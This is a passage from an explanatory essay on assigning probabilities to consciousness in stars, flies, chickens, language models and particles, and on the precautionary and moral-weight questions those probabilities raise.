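| Integrated information theory | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Panpsychism | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Theories nobody has thought of yet | 0.15 | Unknown | Between 0 and 0.15 |

Global workspace theory adds nothing to the probability that a star is conscious, because no part of a star is known to broadcast information to the rest. Biological naturalism also adds nothing, because a star isn't alive. Integrated information theory adds a little, because nobody can calculate a star's phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, so nobody can rule out a high value.

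The total is 0.07 if unknown theories give the star no chance of being conscious, and 0.145 if they give it an even chance. The bottom row can therefore add more than all the named theories combined, although she knows least about it.

One has reason to give a star less than an even chance of being conscious under an unknown theory. Any theory that people come to accept will have to imply that humans are conscious, and will probably explain this by something that brains have and most objects lack. This doesn't show how far below 0.5 the figure should be. But choosing 0.5 simply because one knows nothing would mean choosing it for a teapot or a heap of sand too, and each would then get a credence of 0.075 from unknown theories alone.

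The entry for panpsychism is also debatable, because a star's particles could have experiences without the star as a whole having one. Someone asking about the whole star might enter 0.1 instead of 1, which would cut the lower total from 0.07 to 0.025 even if she considered panpsychism just as likely as before.

### Five levels of description

Chandaria and colleagues shorten the list by sorting theories by the kind of description that matters for consciousness. They assume that people can discover which properties of a system go with experience, and they distinguish five levels at which to look for those properties, with a set of markers for each.

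| Level | What a description covers | Theories that focus on it | Number of markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the system does | Behaviourism | 9 |
| Computation | How it processes information | Global workspace theory, higher-order theory | 7 |
| Causal structure | How its physical parts affect one another | IIT | 7 |
| Organism | How it keeps itself alive | Biological naturalism | 6 |
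| Organism and environment | How it engages with its surroundings through a body | Enactivism, which ties the mind to a living thing's activity in its world | 8 |

Each level includes detail that the level above it leaves out. Two machines can behave alike but run different programs, and two computers can run the same program on differently wired chips. Some theories also require a particular material, such as living nerve tissue. Chandaria and colleagues treat this requirement as a restriction on what counts as a marker, so a silicon workspace would not count as a workspace for someone who holds such a theory.

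For each level, they ask how likely a system is to have the organisation that theorists at that level consider sufficient for consciousness. A marker's *likelihood ratio* is the chance of finding it in a system with that organisation divided by the chance of finding it in a system without it. Suppose that 80 per cent of systems with the right computational organisation monitor their own thinking, compared with 10 per cent of other systems. Finding this ability in a system would then multiply the odds that it has the right organisation by 8.

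The levels form a chain, so evidence about one changes the probabilities for the others. A strict version of the model, in which the right organisation at one level guarantees it at every level above, is too strong. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious but can't move even their eyes, so they show none of the behavioural markers. In their examples, Chandaria and colleagues therefore assume that a system with the right organisation at one level has an 80 per cent chance of having it at the next level up, while a system without it has a 20 per cent chance.

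The last step is the same calculation as for the star, with levels in place of theories:

P(C | E) = w₁ × P(C₁ | E) + w₂ × P(C₂ | E) + … + w₅ × P(C₅ | E).

E is all the evidence from the markers, Cᵢ is the claim that the system has the right organisation at level i, and wᵢ is one's credence that level i is the one that matters.

### A human, a fly and a thermostat

Chandaria and colleagues tried the model on several systems. To illustrate the method, they stipulated which markers each system has instead of measuring them. For language models, they used an optimist's and a sceptic's reading of the same public evidence. The optimist credits language models with most of the markers for behaviour and computation, while the sceptic credits them only with passing conversational tests.

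| System | Equal weight on all levels | 40% each on behaviour and computation | 40% each on organism and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model (optimist) | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model (sceptic) | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The human has every marker and the thermostat has two at most, so the choice of weights makes no difference to either result. For language models, the results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues present this spread as a test of how sensitive the model is to its assumptions, and warn against reading it as an established range for the probability that language models are conscious.

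The optimist's results are little more than the combined weight given to behaviour and computation. With equal weights across the five levels, that combined weight is 0.4 and the result is 0.397. With a combined weight of 0.8, the result is 0.793. The model evidently assigns a probability near 1 to the system passing at those two levels and near 0 to its passing at the other three.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result depends on how the levels are divided. The framework extends a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, which had only three levels and used one of them for a system's physical realisation. Chandaria and colleagues split that level into three, and language models fail at all three. With Marr's original levels weighted equally, the same evidence would have given the optimist about 0.66 instead of 0.397.

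The fly's high score also needs explaining, since only about a third of the philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted that any flies are conscious. The fly has all six markers at the level of the organism and about half of those for behaviour and computation. It probably outscores the language model mostly because it has some markers at every level. Chandaria and colleagues instead say that it does so because detailed organisation makes coarser organisation likely, while coarser organisation is only weak evidence of detailed organisation. But the links they use in these examples are equally strong in both directions. Starting from even odds, certainty about one level raises the probability of its neighbour to 0.8, whether one reasons up or down the chain.

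Its score also depends on treating those six markers as strong evidence of an organisation *sufficient* for consciousness. A biological naturalist who thinks only living things are conscious, but perhaps not all of them, has no reason to agree.

### Chickens, chatbots and made-up probabilities

The framework borrows its statistical method from an earlier model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. That model, described in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), combines thirteen "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, and others are informal, such as judging a system by whether talking to it feels like talking to a person. The model uses 206 markers as evidence about twenty broader features, such as intelligence and self-modelling. Each stance specifies which features count as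 evidence of consciousness and how strongly.

Shiller and colleagues asked experts how likely it was that 2024 language models and chickens had each marker. They supplied the answers themselves for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. They started every system at a probability of 1/6, calculated a result for each stance, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the stances that thirteen specialists found more plausible.

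| System | Lowest result from any stance | Highest result from any stance | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA | Not given | 0.03 | 0.006 |

The model gives a probability of only 0.85 that humans are conscious, partly because it leaves out what each of us knows from our own experience. The model is meant to estimate the credence one should have about a newly discovered species after learning only which markers it had. The figure is also low because certain stances lack good markers.

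We could also use the human results to test the stances. We know that humans are conscious, so a stance that makes this unlikely should lose credibility. Suppose two stances start out equally plausible and, given the markers, the first makes human consciousness 96 per cent likely and the second 60 per cent. By Bayes' rule, learning that humans are conscious should raise the probability of the first from 50 to about 62 per cent. Shiller and colleagues accept that a low figure for humans may be a reason to doubt a stance, but their weights come from the specialists' ratings and do not change in response to the results.

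They also considered adding an unknown theory, like the one in the bottom row of the star table, but decided against it because they had no basis for saying how likely it was or what it would imply about any system. Their average therefore summarizes existing opinion and implicitly gives theories that nobody has thought of a weight of zero. They reply that a general stance can substitute for some of these theories. For example, someone who suspects that consciousness depends on an undiscovered property of brains can use a system's overall similarity to living things as a rough guide to whether it has that property.

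In an earlier attempt, *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) assigned probabilities without a theory of consciousness because he found none satisfying. He was investigating which animals the grant-maker Open Philanthropy should care about. He compared animals with humans, looked for features that consciousness might require, and weighed general considerations such as people's habit of seeing minds everywhere. He concluded that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. He called his probabilities "made-up" and difficult to justify.

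His approach also relied on theory, because he assumed functionalism and illusionism from the start. Someone who began with biological naturalism could study the same animals and reach different figures. His doubt about insects is hard to reconcile with the fly's score of 0.913. New evidence about insects doesn't explain the difference, because the fly's markers were stipulated.

### What is wrong with the numbers?

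The final probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Shiller and colleagues began at 1/6, or odds of 0.2, and ended at 0.08 for language models, or odds of about 0.087, so the evidence multiplied the odds by about 0.43. If that factor stayed the same, someone who began at 0.01 would end at about 0.004, and someone who began at 0.9 would end at about 0.79. They chose 1/6 partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they don't endorse the final probabilities.

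They are more confident in comparisons. Chickens ranked above language models, and language models above ELIZA, from every starting point they tried. This ranking can help someone decide which candidate deserves attention first, but it doesn't show whether the top candidate is probably conscious. It also assumes that all the candidates deserve the same starting point.

Neither the theories nor the markers are independent. Two of the thirteen stances are versions of recurrent processing theory, so with equal weights that idea counts twice. If the team had also split global workspace theory into three versions, it would have counted three times without any new evidence for it. Similarly, if two markers each triple the odds, together they multiply the odds by nine, which raises a candidate's probability from 1/6 to 0.64. But if both markers come from a single ability, so that no system has one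 without the other, the second adds no evidence and the probability should be 0.375. Shiller and colleagues compare this mistake to buying a second copy of a newspaper to check a story in the first. Their model reduces the double counting by grouping related markers under shared features, but does not eliminate it.

Another difficulty is that researchers know what the markers mean mainly from studying humans. Chandaria and colleagues accept that a likelihood ratio estimated for humans may be wrong for a very different system. They recommend distinguishing a marker that is absent from one that doesn't apply, and giving the second kind a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. For a star, the result could depend on this distinction. Someone who records that a star doesn't monitor its own thinking will lower her credence that it is conscious, but she will leave her credence unchanged if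 she decides that nobody knows how to look for such monitoring in a star. If she decides this about all 37 markers, she will end with the probability she started with.

No one can check the final figures against the truth, either. Shiller and colleagues check them partly by asking whether the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA look sensible. This can expose a badly built model, but it also tends to keep the model in line with what people already believe. This check doesn't help with unlikely candidates, because intuition is such poor evidence about them.

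Finally, a precise number can rest on very little evidence. A gambler who assigns 0.07 to an event after seeing it happen in 7 of 100 trials bases that number on observation. The 0.07 for the star came from five invented weights, but a reader who sees only the number can't tell the difference. A single probability also doesn't account for the possibility that there is no fact about whether the star is conscious. Shiller and colleagues treat consciousness as either present or absent, and suggest that readers who think it can be indeterminate might reinterpret the results as degrees.

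### Is it better to give no number?

Chandaria and colleagues call their attitude *structured agnosticism*. They explain what would determine which level matters and whether any AI system is conscious, but they don't answer either question. McClelland, who thinks the evidence supports no position on whether some machines are conscious, would presumably object that the weights are no better supported than the verdicts they replace.

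This objection is right that no experiment justifies giving IIT a weight of 0.2 rather than 0.1. Arguments from typicality can't supply better figures, because their results depend on a disputed choice of reference class. But people who refuse to give a number still have to act. When a government decides whether to license an octopus farm, its choice will reflect some view of how seriously to take the possibility that octopuses suffer.

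Writing the figures down also helps people find out why they disagree. Suppose one person's credence that the star is conscious is 0.02 and another's is 0.2. Their tables might show that they agree about every existing theory and differ only about unknown ones, in which case more data about the star would not bring them closer to agreement. Two people who disagree about a language model might find that they interpret the same experiments differently, and further experiments could help.

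The table is therefore more useful than the total. When a single figure would mislead, one can give a range. With the invented weights for the star, changing only the two doubtful entries can move the total from as low as 0.025 to as high as 0.22, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 0.07. If a range covers nearly everything from 0 to 1, giving it is hardly different from giving no number, and it is better to say so.

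### From credence to precaution

Most people agree that it can be wrong to risk causing suffering. *The Edge of Sentience*, a 2024 book by Jonathan Birch, who led the British review of octopuses and crabs, proposes a way to apply this idea. By sentience he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. He argues that society should then take precautions *proportionate* to the risk, which means doing enough to reduce it but no more than is reasonably necessary. For crabs, this might mean stunning them before boiling but not banning crab fishing. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate, with experts advising them on the evidence.

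The philosopher Jeff Sebo and his co-author Robert Long argue that a being deserves at least some moral consideration if the chance that it is conscious is not negligible. For the sake of argument, they count any chance of at least one in a thousand as non-negligible. We already treat other risks this way. Driving drunk is wrong even if the chance of killing someone on a particular trip is only one in a thousand. They do not claim that the being must count as much as a human. Someone who thinks a being is 10 per cent likely to matter might give its interests 10 per cent of the weight they would otherwise have.

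Theory-weighted credences can easily pass their threshold of 0.001. The invented total for the star, 0.07, is seventy times that. A teapot also passes, because panpsychism alone contributes 0.05 to the credence that there is experience in it. The threshold excludes nothing for anyone whose credence in panpsychism is above 0.001 and who counts experience in an object's particles as enough.

A defender can answer that considering a being does not settle whether an action wrongs it. The being may be conscious but unable to suffer, or the action may not affect it. If a being has a one in forty chance of mattering, and an action has a one in forty chance of harming it if it does matter, the chance that the action wrongs it is one in 1,600, which is below the threshold. People are unlikely to harm a star whatever they do to it, so considering stars would not change how people should act.

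Birch's test excludes the star and the teapot earlier because it requires evidence about the candidate itself. Crabs trade off shocks against the quality of a shell, which is a reason to suspect that they feel something, but no observation of a star or a teapot gives a comparable reason. However, the test relies on people to judge what counts as realistic, and those who are used to dismissing a kind of being may judge badly, as doctors did with newborn babies.

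Precaution can do harm too. Chandaria and colleagues warn that trying to meet the needs of countless AI systems that have no needs could lead to catastrophic neglect of real ones. Treating conscious systems as if they were not conscious could also be an enormous mistake, because nobody knows how many subjects a single widely used system would contain if it were conscious. There might be one for the whole model or one for each conversation.

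Such numbers don't always change what people do. Muehlhauser (2017) reports in *Hi, I’m Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy’s new report on consciousness* that his employer changed some grant recommendations because of his report. But a commenter in the forum thread *new report on consciousness and moral patienthood*, who still rated the report highly five years later, said it had influenced their thinking less than they had expected.

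### Small chances and enormous numbers

A commenter on the Digital Consciousness Model, writing under *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration*, argues that a group's expected total welfare matters much more than the probability that its members are conscious. Expected total welfare is that probability multiplied by the number of individuals and by how well or badly each would fare if conscious. This approach seems sensible for chickens, since a farm with ten times as many could contain ten times as much suffering.

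The same calculation can be applied to stars, of which the observable universe has something like 10²³. With a credence of 0.07, the expected number of conscious stars is 7 × 10²¹, or nearly a trillion for every living human. For particles, the credence hardly matters, because the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ of them. Even a credence of 10⁻³⁰ that each has experiences gives an expected 10⁵⁰ conscious particles. If each had more than negligible moral weight, their interests would outweigh all human and animal concerns. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let a tiny chance of something enormous decide everything in this way.

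One response is to ignore any possibility whose probability falls below some threshold. The usual objection, that small risks can add up, applies when the risks are largely separate. If a factory's waste gives each of 10,000 people a one in 2,000 chance of dying, it will probably kill about five of them and almost certainly kill at least one, so the owner can't excuse himself by saying that each risk was tiny. Particles are alike, so presumably either all of them have experiences or none do, and adding more particles doesn't make it any likelier that one of them suffers. A threshold can therefore exclude a credence of 10⁻³⁰ without excusing the factory, though it can't exclude a credence as large as 0.05 in panpsychism.

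A better reply for stars is that only the effects of our choices matter in deciding what to do, and we can't make stars' lives better or worse, however many of them might be conscious. Particles are harder to dismiss, since we move and heat them all the time. But we have no idea whether heating would be good or bad for them, so the possible harms and benefits of boiling a kettle seem to cancel out.

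But the chances of harm and benefit would have to cancel almost exactly. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Suppose someone thinks heat is more likely to harm a molecule than to benefit it, by one chance in a billion. She should then expect boiling the litre to harm about 3 × 10¹⁶ more molecules than it helps. She could answer that a molecule's experience would be extremely faint, or neither good nor bad. This is plausible, but nobody knows how faint it would be, and the conclusion depends on whether it is faint enough to offset so large a number of molecules.

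One can also reject the multiplication. Someone with a credence of 0.05 in panpsychism might give particles at most 5 per cent of her moral concern, however many there are. This prevents swamping, but her concern would stay the same if the number of particles doubled, and it would be wrong to treat chickens that way. She needs a reason to count every chicken but not every particle, and the quality of the evidence is a reasonable one. Researchers have studied how chickens behave and how their brains work, and further research could show that their conclusions were wrong. The case for particles rests entirely on a theory that no observation of a particle could support or undermine.
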